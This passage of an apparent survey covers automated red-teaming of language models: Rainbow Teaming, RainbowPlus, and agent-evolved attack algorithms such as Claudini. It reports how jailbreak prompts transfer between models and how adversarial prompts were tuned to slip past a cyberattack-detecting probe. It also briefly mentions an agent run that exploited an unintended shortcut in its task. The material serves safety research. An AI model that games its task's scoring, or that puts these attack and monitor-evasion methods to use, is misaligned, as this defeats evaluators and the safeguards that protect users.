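Samvelyan and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the search on Llama 2-chat 7B. One ignored the archive and wrote each new prompt from scratch. This is close to the comparison that AutoDAN's experiments lacked, because the proposal model still writes prompts but doesn't build on earlier ones. The other version used stored prompts as parents but kept each new prompt in its parent's cell. The full search beat both versions, so building on earlier prompts helped, and so did carrying them over from one category to another. A prompt that works for one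 kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another, and the researchers call such prompts stepping stones.

The filter for near-copies made the success rate worse, and the researchers kept it anyway.

| | Success rate | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With filter | 92% | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| Without filter | 99% | 0.79 | 6.4 |

The categories overlap, so without the filter, copies of one strong prompt with a few words changed can spread through the grid. One archive built this way was so repetitive that an ordinary compression program shrank it to less than a sixth of its size. The filter discarded about 24% of new prompts and kept the archive varied. The version without the filter had a higher attack success rate but found fewer different failures, so success rate alone is not enough to compare the two.

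#### Do the prompts work on other models?

The researchers also tested each finished archive on the other models. For these percentages, they allowed four replies per prompt and used Llama Guard as the judge.

| Archive evolved on | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
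| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, an archive kept about half of its success rate when it moved to a new model, but the rates ranged from 1% to 93%. Prompts evolved on the two better-defended Llama models transferred well. Prompts evolved on Mistral and Vicuna mostly failed on the Llamas, presumably because the search had succeeded there without getting past firm refusals. AutoDAN's prompts showed the same asymmetry between Llama 2 and Vicuna. A developer who wants prompts for testing other models should therefore evolve them on the most resistant model available.

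Rainbow Teaming did much worse when the researchers fixed the harmful behaviour in advance. They generated 1,000 prompts for 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, again with four replies per prompt. The attacks succeeded for 41 behaviours according to Llama Guard, but for only seven according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model repeatedly refines one attack, succeeded for 11 and one respectively, using the same proposal model.

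According to Samvelyan, Meta used Rainbow Teaming on its Llama 3 models before release. In the Rainbow Teaming paper's experiments, fine-tuning a model on the discovered prompts made it much harder to attack.

### Later searches

Three later projects kept the grid and changed other parts of the method. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) let each cell hold many prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write the attacks. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolved combinations of ready-made parts. The last column of the table gives each project's main figure, but the figures measure different things.

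| Project | What the search changes | Grid | Targets | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Prompts, many per cell | Category of harm and style of attack | Ten open models, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano | 81.1% of requests broken, on average |
| Wang and colleagues | The weights of four attacker models | 14 categories by 11 styles | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B | 96–98% of cells filled |
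| Mitra | Choices from fixed lists | 6 strategies by 6 encodings by 6 lengths | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Devstral-small-2 | 17% of cells filled |

#### RainbowPlus

Rainbow Teaming's judge compares prompts in pairs, which requires too many comparisons when a cell holds hundreds of prompts. Dang and colleagues instead ran a small safety classifier on each reply and used its probability of "unsafe" as the prompt's fitness. Every prompt that scored above 0.6 joined its cell without displacing another. Rainbow Teaming avoided scores like this because a search can't improve further once it reaches the top of a fixed scale. That limit matters less when the goal is to find many good prompts per cell rather than the single best.

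The RainbowPlus abstract reports 10,418 distinct prompts on Ministral-8B, a small open model, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, and a success rate of 95.55% compared with 54.36%. The two RainbowPlus figures come from different versions of the method. The version that produced 10,418 prompts had a success rate of 87.39% on the relevant dataset, while the 95.55% comes from a version that keeps only the top-scoring prompt in each cell.

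The Rainbow Teaming baseline is also weak. On Gemma-2-9B, its success rate was between 3% and 14%, depending on the dataset that supplied the first prompts. In the original experiments, which had different targets, the rate never fell below 90% without a system prompt. Those experiments also used a proposal model with 70 billion parameters and ran for 2,000 iterations, whereas Dang and colleagues used one with 3 billion and ran for 1,000. On Gemma, the baseline ran for only 1.2 hours, compared with 8.4 for RainbowPlus. RainbowPlus may well be the better method, but these experiments exaggerate the difference.

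A second set of experiments used HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1% of them across 12 target models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest competitor. Almost all of this lead comes from Llama 2, where RainbowPlus succeeded on 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo on 36.3%. Without Llama 2, their averages are 81.3% and 80.9%. RainbowPlus took about 1.5 hours, while AutoDAN-Turbo took 13.5.

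The average also combines very different results for open and commercial models. On the ten open models, most from 2023, RainbowPlus succeeded on 94% of requests. On the two commercial models, it succeeded on 29.0% (GPT-4o Mini) and 6.0% (GPT-4.1 Nano), while AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano. Dang and colleagues suggest that a warm-up phase, in which the search builds on earlier prompts before the test begins, might have helped.

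#### Training the attacker

Wang and colleagues moved the search from prompts to the models that write them. They trained four copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by reinforcement learning, and gave each copy a share of the attack styles. Each copy received an instruction naming a category $c$ and a style $s$, and wrote a prompt $x$, to which the target gave a reply $y$. The reward was the average over replies of

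$$p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)$$

where the first two factors are the probabilities, according to judges, that the category and the style are the requested ones, and $r$ is the probability that the reply is unsafe. If these are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the reward is only 0.072. The prompt worked, but in the wrong style. The formula therefore supplies the check that Rainbow Teaming leaves out when it trusts the proposal model to write for the right cell. The archive's role is to store varied examples for training.

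By this stricter accounting, Rainbow Teaming filled only 40% of the cells on Llama-3.1-8B, 66% on Gemma-2-9B and 46% on Qwen2.5-7B, while the trained attackers filled 96%, 98% and 98%. Part of the gap is probably due to different starting data. Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts that covered 11–13% of the grid, while the attackers were trained on an enriched set that covered 32–37%.

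Wang and colleagues also report a "QD-Score", the sum of the harm scores over all cells. On Qwen, their method scored 130.2 and Rainbow Teaming scored 60.0. Dividing by the number of filled cells gives about 0.86 and 0.85, so on that model their method filled more cells but its prompts were no stronger. On the other two targets, the trained attackers' prompts were also stronger.

Using the same judge for training and evaluation could inflate the scores, so Wang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the attack styles. The scores fell by between 2% and 10%, but their method still scored higher than the two other training methods in the comparison. They did not include Rainbow Teaming in this check.

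#### Evolving from a list

Mitra's search, published in June 2026, generates prompts with code instead of a proposal model. The code picks one of six persuasion strategies and one of six text encodings, then assembles a prompt from templates. Every cell therefore has a readable label, but the search can't produce new strategies or encodings.

Mitra tested one generic placeholder request, with a population of 30 over at most 30 generations. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells and stopped finding new ones after about 20 generations. With a single request and fixed templates, the other two choices mostly determine a prompt's length, so the search probably could not have filled many of the empty cells.

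The best fitness was 1.0 on Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evaluator searched for refusal phrases and gave 0.4 to any ambiguous reply. Mitra found that it had misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 replies. All of Claude's replies scored 0.4, so selection could not favor any prompt over another. That could mean that the model resisted every attack, or that the evaluator was too crude to detect partial success. The three commercial models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers had released successors before the tests in January 2026.

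### Do hand-chosen features limit what the search can find?

Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both list the fixed features as a limitation, and Wang et al. acknowledge that a different list of styles could change their scores.

The original MAP-Elites can find kinds of failure that its descriptor wasn't designed to distinguish, because variation can produce any kind of candidate and the descriptor only decides which cell it goes in. An unforeseen kind of failure stays in the archive if it is the fittest candidate in its cell. But candidates in the same cell compete on fitness alone, so each cell can converge on one kind of failure, much as the whole population can in a genetic algorithm. Suppose a model confuses centuries and also mishandles dates BC, and both weaknesses show up in short "when" questions about history. Those questions share a cell, so the archive keeps only one, and a developer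 who reads it will learn about only one of the weaknesses.

Rainbow Teaming is more restrictive because it prompts the proposal model to write for a given category and style, and the style always comes from a fixed list of ten. The model may still produce an attack in a new style, but it will be stored in the archive under one of those ten.

More features would separate more failures, but a third feature with ten values turns 100 cells into 1,000, so the same budget allows a tenth as many attempts per cell. Keeping several prompts in each cell, as RainbowPlus does, takes less compute. But RainbowPlus distinguishes prompts by their wording, and two differently worded prompts can exploit the same weakness.

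A nearly full archive can also be misleading. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, studied models that score each step of a solution to a maths problem. They counted an edit as a failure if it made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. They proved that the share of covered cells alone guarantees nothing about how bad the worst remaining failure is, because the worst failure of all may be in a cell the search has missed.

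Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities, the worst of which was 1, and treated every cell the search reached as repaired.

| Cells covered | Worst failure remaining |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Going from 55% to 82% made no difference to the worst case. At 96%, more than half of the original worst-case severity remained.

A summary could use "coverage" for either the share of cells the search has filled or the share where it has found a failure, and papers in this field differ in which they report. The trivia archive's 0.97 counts every filled cell, including those whose question the target could answer. The trained attackers' 96–98% also counts every filled cell, even if the reply was harmless. Rainbow Teaming's 92% counts only cells where the search found a failure.

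A real guarantee needs a notion of distance between failures. Suppose that every tested case has a severity of at most $\varepsilon$, that every possible case lies within distance $r$ of a tested one, and that severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then no failure can be worse than

$$\varepsilon + L r$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $L = 0.5$ and $r = 0.4$, the limit is 0.25. For text, $L$ and $r$ are hard to establish, and counting cells doesn't establish either one. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge this problem with their own grid of five kinds of edit in five sizes. New kinds of edit can fall outside the grid, and two edits in the same cell can have quite different meanings.

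Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. would both like software to discover the features automatically. Shelar and Desell already use species instead of a preset grid. But a similarity measure also involves a choice about which differences count, and that choice is harder to inspect than a list of ten topics.

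## Can the search discover attack algorithms as well as single attacks?

A language model can write programs, so it can also propose a program that produces attacks. The candidate is then the program, and the evaluator scores it by running it and checking how well its outputs do. If the evaluator runs program $A$ on $m$ problems, and $f$ is the score of a single output, the program's fitness is

$$F(A) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(A(i))$$

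AutoDAN and Rainbow Teaming need only $f$, because they search for the outputs directly.

Scoring on several problems matters because a program can do well on one of them in a way that doesn't carry over to the others. Suppose each candidate program can test a small model on up to 1,000 practice sums, and must then name 20 sums that the model will get wrong. One program ignores the practice and always returns the same 20 sums. The first model gets all of them wrong, but four other models each get only 10% wrong. A second program studies each model's answers and scores 60% on all five. The fixed list would win if the evaluator used only the first model, but it averages 28% over all five, so the second program wins. The cap of 1,000 practice sums matters too, since a program could otherwise raise its score just by practising for longer.

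Each fitness score now requires a complete search, but the result is reusable. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) describes the trade-off as more computation up front in exchange for a tool that needs almost no language-model calls afterwards. It also reports that only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the record cap set, so the up-front computation can include many failed runs.

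### An evolved attack on image classifiers

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. (EvoPrompt's lead author is a different Guo.) Two of the researchers had helped to build AEL, an evolutionary loop in which a language model designs heuristics, and L-AutoDA used it to search for algorithms that attack image classifiers.

Classifiers have a well-known weakness. A small change to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give it a different label. The attacker wants the smallest change $\delta$ to an image $x_0$ that alters its label $C$:

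$$\min \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x_0 + \delta) \neq C(x_0)$$

L-AutoDA tackles the version of the problem in which the attacker sees only the classifier's label, not its confidence. A standard approach starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and moves towards the original image, keeping each step only if the label is still wrong and the distance has shrunk. L-AutoDA hard-coded this outer loop and evolved only the function that proposes the next step, much as FunSearch evolved only a priority function for cap sets.

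The evaluator ran each candidate on eight small photographs, allowed it 8,000 queries to the classifier per photograph, and returned the average remaining distance, where lower was better. The search used GPT-3.5 to propose candidates and ran for 20 generations of 10 candidates each. Scoring one candidate could therefore take 64,000 queries, and the whole run about 12.8 million.

Guo and colleagues then tested the best evolved program on 1,000 other images, and counted an attack as successful if the final distance was below 0.5. The table compares the program with two human-designed attacks.

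| Queries allowed | L-AutoDA | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 26.2% | 16.1% |
| 10,000 | 80.3% | 65.5% | 24.6% |

The evolved program had the lowest average distance of the three attacks at every budget, and it is the best of them at 10,000 queries. After 2,500 queries, however, almost all of its images were still about 1.5 from the original, too far to be useful, while the other attacks had already finished with some easy images. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sacrifice of early speed for a better result later. The search would accept that sacrifice because the evaluator measured distance only after 8,000 queries, so a program gained nothing by succeeding sooner.

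The comparison is less convincing than the 80.3% makes it seem. HopSkipJump, which the paper treats as the state of the art, did far worse than the older Boundary Attack, so HopSkipJump's settings may not have suited the test. The researchers also ran their search on only one classifier and one dataset, and left other proposal models for later work.

### Evolved fuzzers

In *ELFuzz*, Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025) evolved programs that look for bugs in ordinary software. A fuzzer that corrupts inputs at random works poorly on software that expects a strict format, because the software rejects most of the inputs immediately. Testers therefore write generators that produce inputs in the required format, which is slow work. Csmith, a well-known generator for testing C compilers, has about 80,000 lines of code.

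ELFuzz starts with a Python program that writes random text, and a language model improves it over 50 rounds. In each round, the model produces 200 variants by joining two programs, rewriting lines in the middle of one, or cutting one short and finishing it differently, and the system keeps ten. The language model is CodeLlama-13B, which is small and open and runs on a single graphics card.

The evaluator records exactly which parts of the target's code each candidate reaches, using 1,000 of its outputs. A count would be simpler, but it would throw away useful information. Suppose three fuzzers reach lines 1–60, lines 1–55 and lines 61–80 of a program, and there is room for two. Ranking by count keeps the first two, which together reach 60 lines. ELFuzz keeps the first and third, which reach 80. If $C(F)$ is the code that fuzzer $F$ reaches, the system looks for the $N$ fuzzers in the pool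 $V$ with the largest combined coverage:

$$E = \underset{S \subseteq V,\ |S| = N}{\arg\max} \left| \bigcup_{F \in S} C(F) \right|$$

Finding the exact best set takes too long, so ELFuzz makes repeated swaps from random starting sets and uses the best set it finds. Like an archive, this rule can keep a weak candidate that does something the others don't, but nobody has to choose the features by hand because they come from the target's own code. Attacks on language models have no equally good source of features, as GPTFuzzer's lack of a coverage measure showed.

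The selection rule mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues instead kept the ten fuzzers with the highest coverage counts, the final fuzzers reached between 6.6% and 62.5% less code, depending on the software. Removing any one of the three ways of making variants reduced coverage by at most 26.2%. All of these versions still used the language model, so the experiment can't show how well random edits would have done under the same rule.

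Chen and colleagues tested the evolved fuzzers on seven programs, including the Python interpreter and the database SQLite. In ten minutes of generating inputs, the fuzzers reached more code than any competing method on all seven, by as much as 434.8% on cvc5, a tool for solving logical formulas. Chen and colleagues then used the inputs to start 24 hours of conventional fuzzing. On software with simple formats, the other methods caught up. On SQLite, fuzzing that started from ELFuzz inputs found 216.7% more planted bugs than fuzzing that started from the inputs of GLADE, a tool that works out a format's grammar from examples.

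The time savings look different once the evolution itself counts. On SQLite, fuzzing with ELFuzz inputs took 30 minutes to trigger three quarters of the bugs it would eventually find. The fastest competitor needed 18 hours to trigger as many, but evolving the SQLite fuzzer had taken 40.6 hours. The investment makes sense if testers reuse the fuzzer, or if it finds bugs that other methods would never reach. (The competitor relied on a handwritten grammar, which also takes someone's time.)

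Chen and colleagues also spent 14 days fuzzing the then-current version of cvc5 and found five new bugs, three of which they describe as exploitable. The developers had already fixed two by the time of disclosure. The evaluator rewarded only coverage, which worked as a stand-in for finding bugs. They ran no other method on cvc5 for 14 days, so it is unclear whether a different fuzzer would have found the same five.

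### Claudini

The most ambitious search for attack algorithms so far is *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026). It uses a propose-and-score loop like AlphaEvolve's, but without a classical population. A coding agent writes a new attack method, studies its score and may build on any earlier method, published or its own. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used only Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Panfilov and colleagues later added three other agents.

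Some program searches with harmless goals have also dropped the population. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new circle-packing records at a cost of $28. Its single script keeps only the best program so far and calls the model once per iteration.

#### The random-token task

Most of Claudini's development took place on an abstract task. The evaluator picks ten tokens at random, and an attack method has to find a 15-token input that makes a model produce exactly those ten. Because the target sequences have no meaning, a method has to be good at searching through inputs and can't rely on what the model is already likely to produce.

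The score is a loss, which is AutoDAN's fitness with the sign reversed, so lower is better, and zero means the model is certain to produce the sequence. The paper's formula sums the loss over the ten tokens, but the reported values look like averages per token. If so, a loss of 2.12 means the model typically gives each required token a probability of about 12%, and a loss of 0.12 means about 89%.

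Every method gets the same amount of computation, $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per attack, so a new method can't do better just by running longer. The agent began with 33 methods that were published between 2019 and 2026 and rewritten for this task. All but a few use the target's gradients, as GCG does, so the resulting algorithms work directly only on models whose weights the user has.

The main run used Claude Opus 4.6 and consisted of 100 experiments, each on five random sequences. The agent worked on Qwen-2.5-7B for the first 19 experiments, Llama-2-7B for the next 44 and Gemma-7B for the rest. The researchers switched between these models whenever progress stalled, so the search had some human direction.

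#### The comparison with tuned methods

A published attack may do badly in a new test only because its settings don't suit that test. Panfilov and colleagues therefore tuned the 25 best earlier methods on Qwen, giving each 100 trials of Optuna, a standard tuning program. On the sequences used for development, the best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41. The agent beat that with its sixth experiment, and by its 82nd its loss was about ten times lower.

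The held-out results are a better test because they use new random sequences and add two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, that the search did not use.

| Attack method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, untuned | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Best earlier method, untuned | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
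| Agent's version 15 | 0.63 | 4.39 | 3.11 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.88 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Version 82 beats the best tuned method on average, but by 26%, not tenfold. On Llama-2-7B it does worse than that method and even worse than untuned GCG, although the agent had spent 44 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, an untuned method from 2024 had a loss of 0.27, lower than any of the agent's versions that the paper reports. The claim that the agent's methods outperform all earlier ones therefore holds on average but not on every model.

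The comparison with Optuna is largely fair, even though Optuna tuned on a single model and the agent worked on three. The agent wrote version 15 while it was still working only on Qwen, and that version's average of 1.88 is almost as good as version 82's. The later experiments therefore added little on average. They improved the results on Qwen and Gemma-7B but worsened them on the two models that the agent had never seen.

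The library also includes Lapid and colleagues' genetic search, which mutates random tokens. Its average loss was 10.51, more than twice GCG's. The search doesn't use gradients and was not designed for this task, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works against a chatbot.

Claudini's agent could take two methods apart and combine them, whereas Optuna could only adjust the settings of one method at a time, so the agent's lead doesn't show that agents are better at tuning. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared agents and classical tuners more evenly, on the task of choosing the training settings of a small language model. When both had to work within the same fixed set of options, the classical tuners consistently won, partly because the language models lost track of the results of earlier trials. Agents that could edit the code freely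 needed larger models to compete. A hybrid of the two approaches did best. The task was different from Claudini's, but these results suggest that Claudini's agent did better than Optuna because it could rewrite the method.

The methods the agents discovered also beat earlier ones in tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attack that places hostile instructions in material a model is processing.

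#### Four agents

Panfilov and colleagues repeated the random-token search with three other models as the agent: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.1 from Z.ai. The table gives the losses on Qwen-2.5-7B for each agent's version with the lowest development loss. It leaves out a GPT-5.5 version that exploited an unintended shortcut in the task.

| Agent or method | Development loss | Held-out loss |
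|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| I-GCG-LSGM, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| I-GCG-LSGM, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

All four agents improved on the strongest untuned method, and three improved on the tuned version of it. Opus and Kimi are too close to separate, since the results for both vary by about 0.4 from one sequence to another. The search therefore doesn't depend on one company's model, although GLM did worse than an ordinary tuning program.

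The ranking is less reliable than it looks in the table. The paper appears to rely on one random-token run per agent, the agents used different software to edit and run code, and the researchers set no limit on how much text an agent could generate per experiment. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions priced from $20 to $200, and each run used five data-centre graphics cards.

#### What the library contributes

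Panfilov and colleagues tested how much the agents relied on earlier research by rerunning two of them with GCG as the only starting method. Both agents still had internet access. The table shows the lowest development loss on Qwen.

| Agent | GCG only | All 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

Both agents did far better with the library. Without it, GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress, while Opus went online, found a published way to speed up GCG and downloaded the small extra model it required. Opus's 2.12 therefore relied partly on another piece of human research, and an agent without internet access might have done worse. The 2.12 is still lower than the 3.78 of the library's strongest untuned method, but higher than the 1.70 that the same method reached after tuning.

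A library gives the agent working code for each method and scores that show which methods are worth copying. The experiment removed both together. Testing an agent that had the 33 methods but not their results would show how much of the gain comes from the ideas and how much from knowing which of them work.

### Recombination, tuning and the "lower bound"

Panfilov and colleagues traced each new method back to earlier ones and found little that was fundamentally new. Most of the progress came from merging parts of published methods and then tuning the result. At least 87 of the 124 versions in their account of the random-token search changed only settings. The winning line began when the agent merged two of its own earlier versions, both built from published parts. Another 46 versions then adjusted the settings, and version 82 was the best of them.

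The researchers found most of the new ideas in mechanisms for escaping dead ends. For instance, when a search stopped improving, the agent's code changed a few tokens at random and continued from there. On the random-token task, the best version with such a mechanism reached a loss of 0.37, compared with 0.12 for the recombined and tuned version 82. The best method from one of the jailbreak runs did include an escape mechanism, iterated local search, but this has been in optimization textbooks for decades, so it was new only to this kind of attack.

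*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) explains that research agents offer little beyond classical tuning programs if they only adjust numerical settings within a fixed design. By that standard, Claudini's agent does offer something more, because it merged two methods, which Optuna could not have done. The invention is modest, and close to what Pelleriti and colleagues found in evolutionary coding runs, where winning programs were usually only a few edits away from their seeds.

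Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless argue that their results are a lower bound on what research agents can do. They attribute the lack of novelty to the set-up, in which the agent must run a complete attack to learn anything. A human researcher would test half-formed ideas, look at where an attack gets stuck and build intuition. They suggest that an agent that could work this way might produce more original methods.

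The lower bound is hard to dispute as a claim about what agents can do. The agents found better algorithms on average, so agents can do at least that much when they have a library, a reliable score and researchers who step in occasionally. The bound doesn't guarantee that a typical run will do as well, and the GLM-5.1 run ended up behind a tuned older method.

The paper doesn't test the claim that a better set-up would lead to original ideas, and some of its evidence suggests otherwise. Opus and Kimi independently arrived at the same algorithm with different settings. The researchers think this algorithm may be a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve. The average over the five models barely changed after version 15. And if the gains come from combining published methods, they may run out once an agent has tried the good combinations, unless people or agents add new methods.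 Running the same agents with the same computing budget, but letting them inspect attacks partway through, would directly test whether the set-up limits them.

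## How much of the search's goal lies in the evaluator?

In the sums example, one subtraction in the evaluator turned a search for good arithmetic prompts into a search for bad ones. Real projects have had to change more. Anyone who can rewrite the scoring code can make a working search look for failures if the goal is entirely in the evaluator, but they also have to change the seeds, the instructions and the proposal model if part of the goal is there.

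Three pieces of AI safety theory deal with searches whose goal can be replaced. All predate FunSearch and are mainly about agents and trained neural networks, so they apply only partly to an evolutionary loop.

### Optimisers and what they produce

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a set of possibilities for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

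An evolutionary loop meets this definition as long as the evaluator counts as part of the system. The loop searches through prompts or programs, and its objective is code that anyone with the source can read. The proposal model alone doesn't qualify on these grounds, because it supplies candidates and the evaluator scores them. The model may also search as it writes, but that would be a separate search with its own objective.

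*Searching for Search* (2022) points out that there are clear examples of search but no clear account of what else belongs in the category. This vagueness matters little here, because generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best is about as clear an example of search as there is.

Hubinger and colleagues were mostly worried about searches that produce another optimiser. They call the outer search's criterion the base objective and the inner optimiser's criterion the mesa-objective, and the two can differ. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The reward is the same whether the agent heads for doors or for red things, so nobody will know which it has learned until it encounters a blue door.

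An attack algorithm like Claudini's is an optimiser, unlike a jailbreak prompt, because it searches for inputs using its own loss function. (Hubinger and colleagues would call the search that produced it meta-optimisation, since producing an optimiser was the assigned task. They reserve "mesa-optimisation" for optimisers that emerge because they help with some other task.) This limits what retargeting can do, because a new evaluator redirects the search from then on but doesn't change the loss function of an attack algorithm the search has already produced, wherever anyone runs it.

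### Retargeting a search inside a network

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes retargeting as a way to make an AI system safe. Wentworth assumes that the trained network contains a general-purpose search process that can take in many different goals, and a concept for whatever its developers want it to aim at, such as the user's intention. With good enough tools for reading the network, developers could find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth thinks this would prevent the network from acquiring a different goal from the one in its training objective. Developers would still have to choose the right goal.

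An evolutionary loop's search is retargetable by construction. Its goal is in a separate function, so finding it takes no special tools. This makes the loop an easy case of what Wentworth hoped to do inside a network, but it isn't evidence that networks contain a search like this.

In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and later a co-author of the Gemini paper by Kramár and colleagues, doubted that the systems that matter would contain a retargetable search. Even if they did, he argued, the search might pick the best of ten plans, or of a million, and the result would then depend mostly on which plans it considered. Changing the criterion for choosing among them might not achieve much. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which searches through moves but owes its speed to shortcuts designed for winning. Making it collect as many pawns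 as possible would require new shortcuts.

Wentworth replied that good shortcuts often depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps find a route between almost any two places.

Language-model search uses both kinds of shortcut. A proposal model's command of English is like straight-line distance, because it is useful for almost any search over prompts. Claudini's library of published attacks is more like Stockfish's shortcuts. The agents did far worse without it, but it would help little in a search for something unrelated.

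### A formal definition

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability mathematically. Let $f(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a decision-maker picks an outcome from the set $X$ when its goal setting is $\theta$, and consider two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. The decision-maker is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ of the goal setting such that, for every $\theta$,

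$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta) > f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta)$$

In the sums example, the evaluator gave three prompts scores of 60, 75 and 40, and the search kept the second. Let $A$ contain the second prompt and $B$ the other two. If the second and third prompts swap scores, the search keeps the third. This happens whenever the second prompt originally scores highest, so the search is retargetable from $A$ to $B$.

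Swapping the first and second scores also works. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if $n$ rearrangements work and always lead to different settings, then at least $n$ times as many arrangements of the scores favour $B$ as favour $A$. Of the six ways to arrange three different scores, the second prompt wins in two, and one of the other prompts wins in the remaining four.

They use this result to argue that capable agents will tend to keep their options open, because an agent that remains active can reach more outcomes than one that doesn't. That argument has little bearing on a search over prompts, which doesn't choose among its own futures.

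An evolutionary loop meets the definition, but this is weak evidence that the evaluator controls the search's output, because a program that ignores the evaluator and picks one of the three prompts at random also meets it. The random program never favours $A$ over $B$, so there is nothing to redirect. The definition does exclude a program that always returns the second prompt, whatever the scores.

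The paper's discussion of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari exploration game, is more relevant because a new reward can only steer a search towards things the search can reach. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, so rewards for treasure elsewhere can't redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm, to be much more retargetable because it explores much better.

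### AlphaEvolve on both sides

The closest thing to a paired test is a Google DeepMind project in which Kramár and colleagues built probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a language model, in this case Google's Gemini. The team used AlphaEvolve for two opposite purposes: to design better probes and to improve the adversarial prompts in one of their test sets. One researcher ran all of the AlphaEvolve searches.

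| | Search for detectors | Search for adversarial test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A program that defines a probe | Instructions for a model that writes the test prompts |
| Seed | A simple existing probe design | The team's own red-teaming program |
| Evaluator | Weighted error rates on validation data | Share of attempts that pass the monitor and that a judge counts as harmful |
| What the evaluator needed | Stored records of Gemini's internal activity | Replies from the target, and from a Gemini variant without safety training |
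| Reported result | About half of the error gap closed | Success rate up from 20% to 26% |

The detector search tried about 2,500 designs. The error gap in the table is the distance between the seed's test error and a perfect score, measured with the weights the team was using at the time. On the final test, which used different weights, the seed had a weighted error of 3.53% and the evolved probe 2.53%. Two probes designed by people had errors of 2.50% and 2.64%, and the differences among these three best probes were not statistically significant.

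The evolved probe improved most clearly on attacks hidden in very long inputs, which its evaluator measured. It missed 5% of them, while the seed missed 88%. On known jailbreaks, which the evaluator did not include, the evolved probe was worse than the seed, missing 11% compared with 2%. The two were about equal on short, plain attacks. This is only one comparison, but we would expect this result if the search's goal lay in the evaluator.

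The choice of weights is a policy decision. During the search, a false alarm on an ordinary request counted 50 times as much as a missed attack. The team later settled on a ratio of 10 to 1, so AlphaEvolve had optimized for a different goal from the one they ended up with.

The attack search had more modest success than the detector search, and the team did not release the improved instructions it produced. They used those instructions to build a test set for the detectors. The seed probe missed 43% of the prompts in this set, and the probe evolved by the detector search missed 28%.

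#### The cost of a new evaluator

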